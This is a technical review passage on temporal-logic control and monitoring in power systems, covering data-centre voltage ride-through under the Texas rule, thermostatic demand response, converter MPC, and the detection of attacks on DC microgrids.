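Ordinary aggregate optimization determines how much power the whole population should use and when. *Optimal Power Consumption for Demand Response of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2016) plans total consumption from forecasts of price and temperature, subject to individual comfort ranges. The car controller and the counting method do not account for energy prices, so an operator who wants to save money would also need a planner of this kind. A counting method could then check whether the appliances can follow the plan.

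### When devices differ, messages fail or owners intervene

The counting method allows devices in the same class to differ only slightly. In Nilsson and Ozay's simulation, the rate at which a room warms or cools may differ from the class model by at most 0.025 degrees per hour. One visitor could exceed that limit. A person gives off about 100 watts of heat, which would warm a home that stores 2 kWh per degree by 0.05 degrees per hour. One of the groups that Jang and colleagues simulated has homes with this heat capacity. A planner can define more classes, and the problem grows only in proportion to their number, but each class still has to contain very similar homes.

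The margins for error can also take up much of the comfort range. Jang and colleagues round each temperature to a fine grid, which can add an error of 0.0033 degrees at every step. The simulated rooms shed only about 0.4% of the error per step, so in the worst case it builds up to 0.8 degrees. The controller has to stay that far from both limits, which leaves 0.9 degrees of a 2.5-degree range for planning. In *Data-driven Network-aware Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads with Unknown Dynamics*, Jang, Mathieu and Ozay instead estimate from data the probability that a device will leave its range. This method allows for devices that differ and whose behaviour is unknown, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

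Differences between devices help the timer scheme by keeping the units from synchronizing. Mehta and colleagues tested the scheme with varied units and three days of changing Arizona summer temperatures, and saw no side effects after a two-minute pulse.

A coordinator that uses the 2017 counting method can work out each device's whole schedule in advance and send it once, so devices can still follow it if communication later fails. However, the schedule is not corrected if a room warms faster than expected. The 2022 controller can make such corrections, but it needs up-to-date information on the units and has to send new commands every 40 seconds. The study does not simulate lost messages. The timer scheme needs only one-way communication, and a unit that misses the signal carries on as normal, which makes the pulse slightly smaller.

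Wooding and colleagues randomly varied the cars' response by up to 10%. The frequency still reached the narrow band in simulation, although it took about 48 seconds with cars that can feed power back. That test covers small errors in the fleet's response but not the loss of a large group of cars. Holding 49.85 Hz takes 79% of the fleet's power, so no controller could do it if more than about 21% of the cars were unavailable.

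None of these studies simulates owners overriding the controller. Jang and colleagues assume that temperature settings stay constant and leave changing ones to future work. A planner could allow for overrides by assuming that a certain number of overridden units might all be on at once and lowering the cap for the rest by that number. In the 20,000-unit example, even a controller that could switch arbitrarily fast would have room for only about 560 such units, less than 3% of the fleet, under the cap of 6,000. More owners than that might well turn their thermostats down on a very hot day, when a cap on air conditioning is likely to matter most.

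## Keeping data centres connected during voltage dips

Many data centres have disconnected from the grid at the same moment without the grid operator asking them to. In July 2024, one fault in Virginia led to the loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre load. Texas has since adopted a rule that requires large new data centres to stay connected through most voltage dips. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) translates this rule into STL. Its system, SolVRT, looks for a controller that complies with the rule. If there isn't one, SolVRT works out which requirements conflict and how much extra equipment would resolve the conflict.

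### The 2024 event in Virginia

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the event. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces it to a lightning arrestor that failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line, then automatically reconnected it several times in case the fault had gone. Each failed attempt caused another voltage dip, so there were six dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

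Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), most of which run the servers from batteries during a dip and return them to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites also count the dips. After three within a minute, they typically switch to their backup supply until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip in Virginia came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The voltage and frequency then rose, though not to dangerous levels.

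A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the lost load at about 3,800 MW, the most the regional grid operator PJM has experienced. According to the American Public Power Association, losing the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, and a second drop in load followed.

### What the Texas rule requires

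Texas regulators approved the final rule on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. It appears in the *PUCT Report* (2026) from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. SolVRT uses the May draft, ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), whose voltage section has the same wording. The rule exempts sites that were running, or had settled their connection agreements and funding, by 14 November 2025.

The table gives the main requirements for low voltage, with normal voltage as 1.

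| Voltage | Minimum time the site must stay connected | Power it must keep drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No limit | The level before the disturbance |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds | May fall only in proportion to the voltage |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds | The same, with exceptions |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.25 seconds | None |
| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds | None |

Once the voltage is back above 0.90, the site has two seconds to return to at least 90% of the power it drew before the dip. For example, if a site is drawing 200 MW when the voltage falls to 0.85, it must keep drawing at least 170 MW during the dip and return to at least 180 MW within two seconds of the recovery.

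A separate paragraph addresses the cause of the Virginia event by prohibiting a site from disconnecting merely because it has counted a certain number of dips. If the site's equipment makes such a counter unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

### Three clauses and one worst-case dip

SolVRT's specification uses the grid voltage $v_g$ where the site connects, the lowest voltage $v_i$ at the servers' supply points inside the site, and the power $p$ that the site draws from the grid. The power just before the fault is $p_{\text{pre}}$. If the fault begins at time $t_f$ and the grid voltage recovers at $t_r$, the three clauses are

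$$\begin{aligned}&\text{always within } [t_f,t_r]:\quad v_i \ge 0.9,\\ &\text{always within } [t_f,t_r]:\quad p \ge \mu,\\ &\text{eventually within } [t_r,t_r+2]:\;\text{always within } [0,T_{\text{hold}}]:\quad p \ge 0.9\,p_{\text{pre}}.\end{aligned}$$

The first clause keeps the site connected by preventing the internal voltage from staying below 0.9, which would make the site's protection disconnect it. The second sets the power floor $\mu$, which is $v_g\,p_{\text{pre}}$ when the grid voltage is between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero when it is lower. The third sets the recovery deadline and adds a hold time $T_{\text{hold}}$, so that a momentary return to 90% doesn't count.

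The times in these clauses depend on the dip, and the rule covers infinitely many possible dips, so Wang and colleagues use a single worst-case voltage trace. At each moment after the fault begins, the trace is at the lowest voltage at which the rule still requires the site to be connected. For the Texas rule, it is zero for the first 0.15 seconds, 0.35 until 0.25 seconds, 0.5 until 0.5 seconds and 0.8 until 2 seconds, after which the voltage recovers. So $t_f$ is 0, $t_r$ is 2 seconds, and the site must be back at 90% by 4 seconds.

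Once these times are fixed, the first two clauses become one voltage bound and one power bound for each time step. Only the third clause leaves a choice, and bounds that start at its deadline can replace it, as with the frequency deadlines in microgrids.

This trace is the worst case for staying connected, but it may not be for the power floor. The floor is proportional to the voltage, so a shallower dip requires the site to draw more power. A controller that handles this trace could therefore fail on a shallower dip, and the proof for this trace does not cover every dip in the rule. Wang and colleagues recognize that the deepest dip may not be the hardest, and their later analysis tests 81 depths separately.

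### The simulated site

A data centre can raise its internal voltage during a dip by injecting reactive power. This is power that flows back and forth in an AC circuit without doing net work, but it changes the voltage across lines and transformers. The electronic converters in the UPS can supply it, within a limit that covers both kinds of power:

$$P^2 + Q^2 \le S^2,$$

where $P$ is active power in megawatts, $Q$ is reactive power in megavars (MVAr) and $S$ is the converter's rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A 25 MVA converter that carries 20 MW for the servers therefore has 15 MVAr left to support the voltage.

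The simulated site draws up to 200 MW. It has eight 20 MW groups of servers, a UPS converter for each group, two 20 MVA battery systems and 40 MW of cooling. Its power draw follows measurements from an AI training job. The team connected the site to a simulated transmission grid with 140 nodes and applied faults near the connection point. The faults lasted 2 seconds for shallow dips and 0.5 seconds for deeper ones.

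The team compared the SolVRT controller with no controller and with a penalty controller based on earlier work by Xie and colleagues. At each step, the penalty controller minimizes

$$\|v_i - 1\|^2 + c\,\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2,$$

where $u$ lists the active and reactive power of the converters and $u_{\text{nom}}$ is their normal setting. A large weight $c$ discourages the controller from departing from normal operation. All the runs in the table used 40 MVA converters. The first four had the same fault, which pulled the grid voltage down to 0.71 when there was no controller.

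| Controller | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | The site disconnected after 0.02 seconds and drew no power |
| Penalty, $c = 5$ | The internal voltage reached only 0.79, and the site disconnected at once |
| Penalty, $c = 0.8$ | The internal voltage held at about 0.90 for 0.3 seconds, then slipped, and the site disconnected |
| Penalty, $c = 0.001$ | The internal voltage stayed near 1, and the site complied |
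| SolVRT, with dips to 0.83, 0.70 and 0.54 | The internal voltage stayed just above 0.90, and the site complied each time |

The run with no controller shows that this site needs voltage support. The penalty runs show that a controller with a badly chosen weight can start well and then fail partway through a fault. Wang and colleagues rightly point out that an engineer cannot tell in advance from the penalty formula which weights will comply.

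### The missing comparison

The penalty controller does not know the rule. Its objective contains no trip limit, power floor or deadline, so its failures show the value of including these limits, which ordinary constrained MPC could also do. A like-for-like baseline would minimize the same effort as SolVRT, subject to

$$v_i \ge 0.905, \qquad p \ge \mu, \qquad P^2 + Q^2 \le S^2 \text{ for each converter},$$

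with the 90% target as a further bound on $p$ after the deadline. The extra 0.005 in the voltage bound is the margin that SolVRT keeps. The site's network model is linear, so this problem is convex and needs no 0/1 variables. Its solution would be the same as SolVRT's, unless the optimal plan made use of the choice of recovery time, and in these tests recovery was never the difficulty.

The controller doesn't need to plan ahead to satisfy the first two clauses. The network model has no memory, and Wang and colleagues leave out the batteries' state of charge, so a decision at one step does not affect what is possible at the next. In the grid simulation, the controller measures the voltage every 0.02 seconds and treats it as constant over the planning horizon. During the dip, it effectively solves the same small problem again with each new voltage.

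Leaving out the state of charge is reasonable for events this short. Supplying 60 MW for half a second drains the batteries by only about 8 kWh. However, a full battery cannot absorb power, so the assumption requires some spare capacity.

SolVRT's choice of objective is less sensible, because minimizing effort holds the internal voltage only 0.005 above the level at which the site disconnects. In the microgrid study by Zhang and colleagues, a schedule with no added margin met its deadline in the simplified model but missed it in a detailed simulation. Wang and colleagues simulate the grid in detail but describe no separate, more detailed model of the site's internal network, so their tests may not reveal the same problem. Supplying reactive power for a few seconds costs little, so an engineer could reasonably use the spare converter capacity to hold the voltage higher, as the penalty controller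 with the smallest weight does.

### Finding the conflict and sizing the equipment

The 40 MVA converters in these tests are an upgrade from the 25 MVA converters in the design on which Wang and colleagues based their site. With the 25 MVA converters, SolVRT finds that no controller can satisfy the specification for every dip down to 0.5. For each dip depth, it searches for the most power the site can draw while staying connected, then compares this with the floor. It assumes the fault occurs at the worst moment, when the site is drawing its full 200 MW.

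At grid voltages between 0.62 and 0.65, the site can stay connected or meet the power floor, but not both. Below 0.62 it cannot stay connected, because the converters cannot hold the internal voltage even at full capacity. The recovery clause never fails.

A rough calculation explains these limits. When the grid voltage is 0.63, the site needs 234 MVAr to raise its internal voltage to 0.90, or about 87 MVAr for each 0.1 of voltage. The eight converters and two battery systems have a combined rating of 240 MVA. The table treats them as a single converter and adds the 40 MW of cooling, which does not pass through a converter.

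| Grid voltage | Reactive power needed (MVAr) | Most the site can draw (MW) | Power floor (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 173 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.65 | 217 | 143 | 130 |
| 0.64 | 225 | 123 | 128 |
| 0.63 | 234 | 93 | 126 |
| 0.62 | 243 | Cannot stay connected | 124 |

SolVRT gives 92 MW at 0.63, and its two limits are within about 0.01 of those in the table. The calculation is crude, since reactive power from the batteries is less effective than that from the converters. For a real site, an engineer would want SolVRT's more detailed network model. But the conflict follows from the converter limit and two bounds, without any temporal logic.

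SolVRT also finds the smallest change that would restore compliance, by repeating the feasibility test with different equipment. It considers three changes:

- **Larger converters.** Raising each UPS converter from 25 to 38 MVA is enough. The rough calculation gives 39 MVA.
- **More reactance between the site and the grid.** If this is 1.49 times as large, each MVAr changes the internal voltage more, and the existing converters suffice. It would also make the internal voltage more sensitive to the site's own load in normal operation.
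- **A cap on computing.** Limiting the site to 64 MW, 32% of its rated power, lowers the floor enough to remove the conflict between the first two clauses. At a grid voltage of 0.62, the floor is then about 40 MW, which the cooling alone would draw. The cap doesn't help with deeper dips, because the site still cannot stay connected.

This is useful to know before buying equipment. An owner who knew only that the data centre failed the rule might try a software limit first, but SolVRT shows that even a very severe limit would not be enough.

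Ordinary optimization can provide the same diagnosis. The standard approach is to find an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a set of constraints that no plan can meet together but that becomes feasible if any one of them is removed. Wang and colleagues cite a 1991 method for finding such sets in linear programs, and the commercial solver Gurobi has a built-in function for it. SolVRT has only three clauses, so it can test every combination.

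The specification lets SolVRT name the conflicting requirements in its diagnosis. A solver might report that the voltage bound at step 12 conflicts with the power bound at step 12, whereas SolVRT reports that "stay connected" conflicts with "hold the power floor". An engineer can get the same result by labelling the constraints in an ordinary program, but having the labels from the start would help when there are many requirements.

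### What the translation exposed and what it left out

Translating the rule exposed two gaps in its wording. First, the rule repeatedly refers to the "pre-disturbance" level of power without defining how to measure it. Suppose a training job alternates between 200 and 120 MW every few seconds, and a fault occurs at a peak. If the pre-disturbance level is the power at that instant, the site must return to 180 MW. If it is the average, 160 MW, the target is 144 MW. The higher target could force the batteries to absorb up to 60 MW whenever the job returns to its lower level. Wang and colleagues use the power at the instant of the fault.

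The other gap is that the rule does not state how long the site must stay at 90% after the recovery. Read literally, it might allow a site to reach 90% just before the deadline and then disconnect. Wang and colleagues add the hold time to exclude this. The final rule has both gaps because its voltage section is the same as the draft's.

The first gap would have come up in ordinary MPC too, because an engineer has to give the program a number for $p_{\text{pre}}$. The second is easier to miss, because an engineer could write a 90% bound for every step after the deadline without noticing that this requires the site to hold its power and the rule doesn't. Writing the rule with "eventually" makes the missing hold time more obvious. Regulators could benefit from formalizing a rule this way while it is still a draft.

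The translation also left out exceptions that matter for the main result. For dips below 0.8, a site approved by 1 January 2028 must hold the proportional power floor only "if capable". A site approved later may instead move its load to another supply during the dip, as long as it is back at 90% within half a second of the voltage recovering. SolVRT makes the floor mandatory for dips down to 0.5.

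The 25 MVA site fails only at voltages of 0.65 and below, where these exceptions apply. SolVRT shows that no controller satisfies its formula, but the formula is stricter than the rule. The site might comply with its existing converters by running the servers from batteries during deep dips and quickly returning them to the grid. An owner should check this before paying for converters that are 50% larger.

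For the later sites, the exception also lets them either hold the floor or return within half a second. An STL formula could include both options, but so could a single 0/1 variable or two separate optimization problems. The omission is fairly easy to find because SolVRT's specification is about 30 lines long. This supports the second section's argument that people can check a short formal specification. However, somebody still has to compare the specification with the legal text, because a proof cannot reveal that the formula differs from the rule.

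SolVRT also does not address the main cause of the 2024 event. Most of the load disconnected because of the dip counters, and SolVRT's specification has no clause about repeated dips. Changing the counters' settings might have prevented most of the loss without a new controller. The Virginia dips went down to between 0.25 and 0.40, where the Texas rule has no power floor and SolVRT's tests do not apply. SolVRT's analysis leaves out high voltage, which seems to have contributed to the second drop in 2026, although Wang and colleagues say their language can express it.

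In Texas, data centre owners must demonstrate ride-through with simulation models of each site, using standard grid software, and must validate the model of the UPS converter with a hardware-type test, according to workshop slides from ERCOT (2026). A formal proof would therefore not be enough to show compliance. A proof about a linear model could help with the design, but these tests cover converter behaviour that the linear model leaves out.

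Temporal logic may be more useful when an owner must follow several rules. Denmark's rule has the same three parts as the Texas one, but it allows power to fall to zero in any dip and sets recovery targets of 80% after 5 seconds, 90% after 20 and 95% after 30. An Irish proposal, as Utility Dive describes it, would generally require recovery to 90% within half a second. In the United States, federal regulators ordered NERC in July 2026 to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November.

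With SolVRT, an engineer could replace a rule without rewriting the controller. An ordinary program that read the voltage bands, floors and deadlines from a table could do the same, as long as every rule kept the three-part structure. STL would have a clearer advantage if a new rule introduced a different kind of timing, such as a limit on repeated disconnections.

### Computing fast enough for a converter

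The simulated site disconnects when its internal voltage has been below 0.9 for 0.02 seconds, which is also the interval between the controller's measurements. If a dip begins just after a measurement, the controller has almost no time to solve its problem and act. Wang and colleagues do not report how long each solution takes to compute, so it is unclear whether SolVRT could run on real equipment.

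The aircraft converter study by Hirose and colleagues does report computing times. After a surge, the voltage had to recover by a deadline, and the current had to stay above a minimum in the meantime. Converters are nonlinear, which normally makes the optimization hard, so the team used a Koopman model. Such a model describes a nonlinear system by tracking extra quantities that change approximately linearly.

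Suppose, for example, that $x$ shrinks by a tenth at each step and that $y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + x_k^2$. The square makes the system nonlinear. But if the model also tracks $s = x^2$, then $s_{k+1} = 0.81\,s_k$ and $y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + s_k$, so every equation is linear. This linear model is exact, but the one for the converter is an approximation with 511 quantities, 500 of which are functions with randomly chosen centres.

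One of the 511 quantities is the robustness of the temporal-logic formula, and a bound on its predicted value replaces the 0/1 variables. The table gives the average time per step on the same computer. The second solver cannot handle 0/1 variables.

| Controller | Gurobi (ms) | quadprog (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman MPC without the deadline | 36.8 | 11.3 |
| Koopman MPC with STL and 0/1 variables | 77.0 | Not possible |
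| Koopman MPC with predicted robustness | 37.4 | 14.3 |

Removing the 0/1 variables halves the solve time on the same solver, and most of the remaining speed-up comes from changing the solver. Even the controller with no deadline is too slow to update once per AC cycle.

The study does not include the standard controller with a voltage bound at the second cycle as a baseline. That controller would not need 0/1 variables either. The model already tracks the voltage and current margins, so the bounds would be linear, and the problem should take about as long to solve as the version with predicted robustness.

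All the results come from simulation. The team ran the standard Koopman controller on an experimental circuit earlier in 2026 but left a hardware test of the temporal-logic version to future work.

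## Using temporal logic to monitor buildings and microgrids

A monitor reads measurements as they arrive and reports whether they satisfy a temporal-logic formula, by what margin, or whether a violation has become unavoidable. Monitoring is easier than control because it doesn't require finding a plan, which a converter controller has only milliseconds to do. A monitor also sends no commands to the equipment, so an operator can add one without replacing the existing controls.

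Checking whether a recorded signal satisfies a formula takes far less computation than finding a signal that does. An "or" in the formula makes an optimizer choose between alternatives, but a program checking a recorded signal just takes the larger of their two margins. The hardest test formula of Raman and colleagues took about four minutes to solve, but computing its margin for a given signal takes at most a few thousand comparisons.

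While a signal is still arriving, a monitor can calculate the range in which the final robustness must lie. Chen and colleagues use one such method, by Deshmukh and others. For example, the temperature trace from the first section begins 18.6, 19.4, 20.3. If the formula is "eventually at 20 or above, steps 0 to 4" and the sensor can read up to 45 degrees, then after two readings the final robustness must lie between −0.6, the best margin so far, and 25. The formula could still be satisfied or violated. The third reading raises the lower limit to 0.3, so the formula is satisfied whatever follows.

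### Attacks on direct-current microgrids

A direct-current (DC) microgrid connects its sources and loads through electronic converters. Many designs have no central controller. Instead, the converters exchange measurements over a network and adjust their outputs to hold the voltage steady and share the load. *Signal Temporal Logic-Based Attack Detection in DC Microgrids* (Beg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) uses STL to detect false-data injection, in which an attacker alters these measurements, and denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt the communication.

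Their monitor compares the converters' voltages and currents with operating limits over time and quantifies the impact of an attack, without needing a model of the microgrid. The team demonstrated it with a physical microgrid setup or with hardware connected to a simulator, which is a harder test than most of the STL controllers in earlier sections faced. The abstract reports successful detection but no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because a monitor that checks 100 times a second and is wrong once in a million checks would raise about nine false alarms a day.

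A hypothetical 48-volt microgrid shows what a monitor like this can detect. Four converters adjust their outputs until the average of their reported voltages is 48. An attacker lowers one report by 4 volts, so the average appears to be 47, and the converters raise the true voltage to 49. The monitor checks the formula

$$\text{always, eventually within } [0,10]:\quad 47.5 \le v \le 48.5,$$

with one step every hundredth of a second. The voltage stays outside the band, so the monitor raises an alarm, and the robustness of −0.5 gives the size of the effect. If the attacker lowers the report by only 1.6 volts, the true voltage rises to 48.4 and there is no alarm.

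A threshold alarm with a timer would do the same. It counts consecutive readings outside the band, resets to zero when a reading is inside, and sounds at the eleventh, which is also when the monitor can declare a violation. To get the same margin, the alarm only has to record which of the eleven readings came closest to the band. For a single limit like this, STL is another way to write an alarm that engineers already use.

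Both alarms respond to the effect of an attack, which a short circuit could also cause. Later work by the same group covers attacks and physical faults together. *Formal online resiliency monitoring in microgrids* (Beg, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) uses metric temporal logic to check operating limits on a standard 34-node test network and on a cluster of DC microgrids, again with hardware connected to a simulator. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in Microgrids Using Time-Frequency Logic* (Beg, Nguyen and colleagues) examines the frequencies in a signal, which could reveal an unusual oscillation that stays within the voltage limits.

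A monitor that checks only voltage limits can miss an attack on a microgrid. *Self-Healing Secure Blockchain Framework in Microgrids* (2022) describes a stealth attack on a DC microgrid with four units, in which the voltages returned to their set points while the attack continued. Such a monitor would then have reported no violation. A detection measure based on data from neighbouring units responded immediately, but an attacker who knew how it worked could falsify those data too.

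The ordinary way to catch false data is to compare each measurement with a prediction and raise an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large. Suppose a sensor reports 48.4 volts at a converter. The meter at the load reads 46.7 volts and 10 amperes, and the line between them has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, so the converter must be at 47.7 volts. Both values are inside the band, but the residual is 0.7 volts. If measurement errors never exceed 0.2 volts, somebody has altered the data or a sensor is faulty. *False Data Injection Attack Detection for DC Microgrids Using Partial Load Measurements* (Elrayyah and Sozer, 2026) simulates a detector of this kind with data from smart meters at the loads. *Cyberattack Detection for Converter-Based Distributed dc Microgrids* (2022) removes the influence of unknown loads from the residuals and tests the method on a laboratory platform.

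An engineer can write a residual test in STL as "always, the residual is at most 0.2", so the extra detection ability comes from the model, which Beg and colleagues' STL method does not use. Their earlier method, in Beg, Johnson and Davoudi (2017), *Detection of False-Data Injection Attacks in Cyber-Physical DC Microgrids*, did use a model. It infers properties that seem to hold during operation, such as a range for a voltage, and compares them with the properties that hold in every state the model can reach. A mismatch indicates an attack. Model-based detectors can also miss attacks. *Distributed Cyber-Attack Detection in the Secondary Control of DC Microgrids*, which uses limited knowledge of neighbouring units, identifies a class of attacks that its detector cannot find.

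STL compares more favorably with detectors learned from data. *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior* (2023) notes that such detectors typically separate normal from abnormal data with a high-dimensional surface that even specialists find hard to interpret. People with a basic knowledge of temporal logic can read a learned STL formula. An operator deciding whether to shut down a microgrid would benefit from knowing which limit the system broke and for how long. It is uncertain whether the formulas also detect attacks better. *Detection of Smart Grid Integrity Attacks Using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) predicts that learned formulas will be more accurate than other data-mining methods, but leaves the full experiments and the comparison to future work.

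### Predicting that a room will miss its deadline

Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a model to raise an alarm before a deadline has passed. One of their simulated examples is a building with a single heated zone. The temperature must be between 20 and 25 degrees at some point in the first 8 minutes, and at every minute from 10 to 15. It is 0 degrees outside and the heater is at 55. With $x_k$ for the temperature after $k$ minutes and $u_k$ for the opening of the heater valve, between 0 and 1, the model is

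$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.06\,x_k + 0.08\,(55 - x_k)\,u_k.$$

A monitor needs a model of the room to rule out that a freezing room will reach 20 degrees in the next minute. The model also lets it calculate the lowest temperature from which full heating still meets the 8-minute deadline.

| Minute | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature that still allows 20 °C in time (°C) | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 20.0 |

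In one trace the room is too cold at minute 4, and the monitor reports failure four minutes before the deadline. The software calculates the limits in advance with a backward search like the one for the electric-car controllers, so a building with many rooms could again need too much computation.

Yu and colleagues also report an early verdict of violation at minute 10 for another trace, but the published equation doesn't support it. The room must be in the band at minute 10, and the heater can keep it there from any temperature in the band. The verdict was therefore false if the room was in the band, and if the room was outside it, a monitor without a model would have reported the violation at the same moment. A monitor using the model could have given a real warning at minute 9 if the room was above 26.6 degrees, because it could no longer cool to 25 by minute 10, even with the heater off.

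The software approximates the limits, which can cause false alarms if the approximation is too strict or missed failures if it is too generous. Yu and colleagues prefer strict limits for safety-critical systems. In an office, where a missed alarm means people meet in a cold room, staff might reasonably prefer generous ones.

The weather can also cause false alarms, because the model treats the outdoor temperature as fixed. A room at 10 degrees at minute 4 is below the limit in the table. But if it is 5 degrees outside instead of 0, full heating brings the room to 20.7 degrees by minute 8. A monitor that allowed for a range of outdoor temperatures would avoid this mistake and give its warnings later.

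For a single deadline, an ordinary alarm could do the same job if its threshold for each minute came from the table. A building with MPC already has an equivalent, because its optimization problem becomes infeasible under exactly the condition this monitor detects. Yu and colleagues mention the direct method of solving such a problem at every step, but they calculate the limits in advance, mainly to save computation. The monitor is therefore most useful in a building with a simple thermostat, although someone would first have to fit a thermal model.

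The warning also comes too late for the heater to help, because the monitor declares failure only when no heater setting would work. Staff could still move the meeting or bring in a second heater. They would have little time in the published model, where the room cools from 20 to 10.8 degrees in ten minutes with the heater off. Most real rooms change temperature far more slowly, so the warning could come much earlier.

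### Adding up the time outside the limits

Chen and colleagues add an operator to STL for limits on total time, which a timer that restarts after every excursion cannot enforce. The operator requires a condition to hold for at least a given number of steps in an interval, and the steps do not have to be consecutive. With one reading a minute, "outside the comfort band for at most ten minutes in the hour" becomes "inside the band for at least 50 of the 60 readings".

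The robustness of "at least $n$ steps" is the $n$th largest margin in the interval. In the first section's trace, the margins for 20 degrees were −1.4, −0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and −0.3. "At least two steps at 20 or above" has robustness 0.3, the second largest. "At least three" has robustness −0.3, so the trace violates it.

The main energy example comes from IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting small generators and batteries to the grid. The standard limits how long such equipment may cause overvoltage in any one-minute window.

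| Instantaneous voltage (normal peak = 1) | Maximum total time above it per minute |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 16 ms |
| 1.4 | 3 ms |
| 1.7 | 1.6 ms |
| 2.0 | None |

One 1-millisecond spike above 1.7 doesn't break the rule, but two together do. With readings every 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, of which at most 16 may be above 1.7. Stating this in standard STL by listing selections of steps, as for the household comfort limit, would take about $5 \times 10^{83}$ selections. The new operator is therefore necessary if the requirement has to be a formula.

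Chen and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated microgrid. In one trace, two short circuits occurred in the first 0.07 seconds. The monitor detected violations of the 1.4 voltage limit at 0.072 seconds and the 1.7 limit at 0.0754 seconds, so the rest of the minute did not need to be simulated. Over 100 traces, stopping early cut the simulation time for the complete rule from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds, while the monitoring took 200 seconds. For the 1.3 limit alone, stopping early saved only 45 seconds, less than the 198 seconds the monitoring took. A trace without violations has to run almost to the end, because a late fault could still break the rule. These savings apply to testing designs in simulation, since a real grid keeps running after the monitor reaches a result.

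An ordinary counter can enforce the same rule. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the voltage is above 1.7 at step $k$ and 0 otherwise. The number of such steps in the latest minute is

$$c_k = c_{k-1} + a_k - a_{k-600000},$$

and the alarm sounds when $c_k$ reaches 17. Each new reading takes one addition and one subtraction. The monitor by Chen and colleagues does more work because it keeps the readings sorted to find the margin. That could be useful to a designer who wants to know how close a microgrid came to breaking the rule, but an operator who needs only an alarm can use the counter.

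The published formulas also contain a unit error. In one version a minute is 600,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and in another it is 60,000 steps, which is six seconds. An engineer could make the same mistake with a counter. A language that accepted "one minute" and did the conversion itself would prevent it.

In a second energy example, a battery absorbs surplus solar power. It must charge at more than 100 kilowatts until some moment within the next two hours, after which the voltage must stay below 1.1 for at least 50 minutes of the following hour. Because this rule depends on future voltage, a controller would need a forecast to know when the battery may stop charging, and a monitor might have to wait three hours to determine whether the rule was met. If an operator wants the battery to stop after a stable hour, a rule about the past hour is a better fit, and a counter can check it as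 the readings arrive.

### Monitoring beside an existing controller

Monitoring is easier to justify than STL control because it takes less work to add. The model and controller software took almost half the working time in the Berkeley office trial. A monitor that only checks limits would avoid nearly all of that work, though it would still need sensors and a data connection. Buildings with thermostats could use one too.

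A formula is most useful as an independent check on a controller built another way. Engineers can apply the same formula to simulations, field recordings and live measurements to find mistakes in hand-written constraints, or modelling errors like the one that made a microgrid schedule miss its deadline in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Separate alarm programs for each stage could also do this, but the team would have to keep them consistent. The advantage of using one formula probably grows with the number of timed rules. None of the studies in this section reports fewer missed faults, fewer false alarms or less engineering time than with timers and counters.

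A monitor cannot guarantee that a system will stay safe, because it checks only past behaviour, and only the quantities its sensors measure at the times they measure them. If an attacker controls those sensors, the monitor may report that the system satisfies a formula it is violating. The formula may also omit the cause of the next failure, as SolVRT's specification omits the repeated voltage dips that disconnected the Virginia data centres.

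An alarm prevents a violation only if something acts on it in time. In the room that Yu and colleagues simulate, a backup could switch the heater to full power, but it would have to act before the temperature fell below the limits in the table. If the backup checks once a minute and the normal controller might leave the heater off until the next check, the backup has to take over at minute 4 whenever the room is below 14.3 degrees, not 10.5, because one more minute without heat could leave the room too cold to recover in time. This backup can guarantee the 8-minute deadline if the model is exact and the heater works, but it issues commands, so the engineer is again designing a controller.
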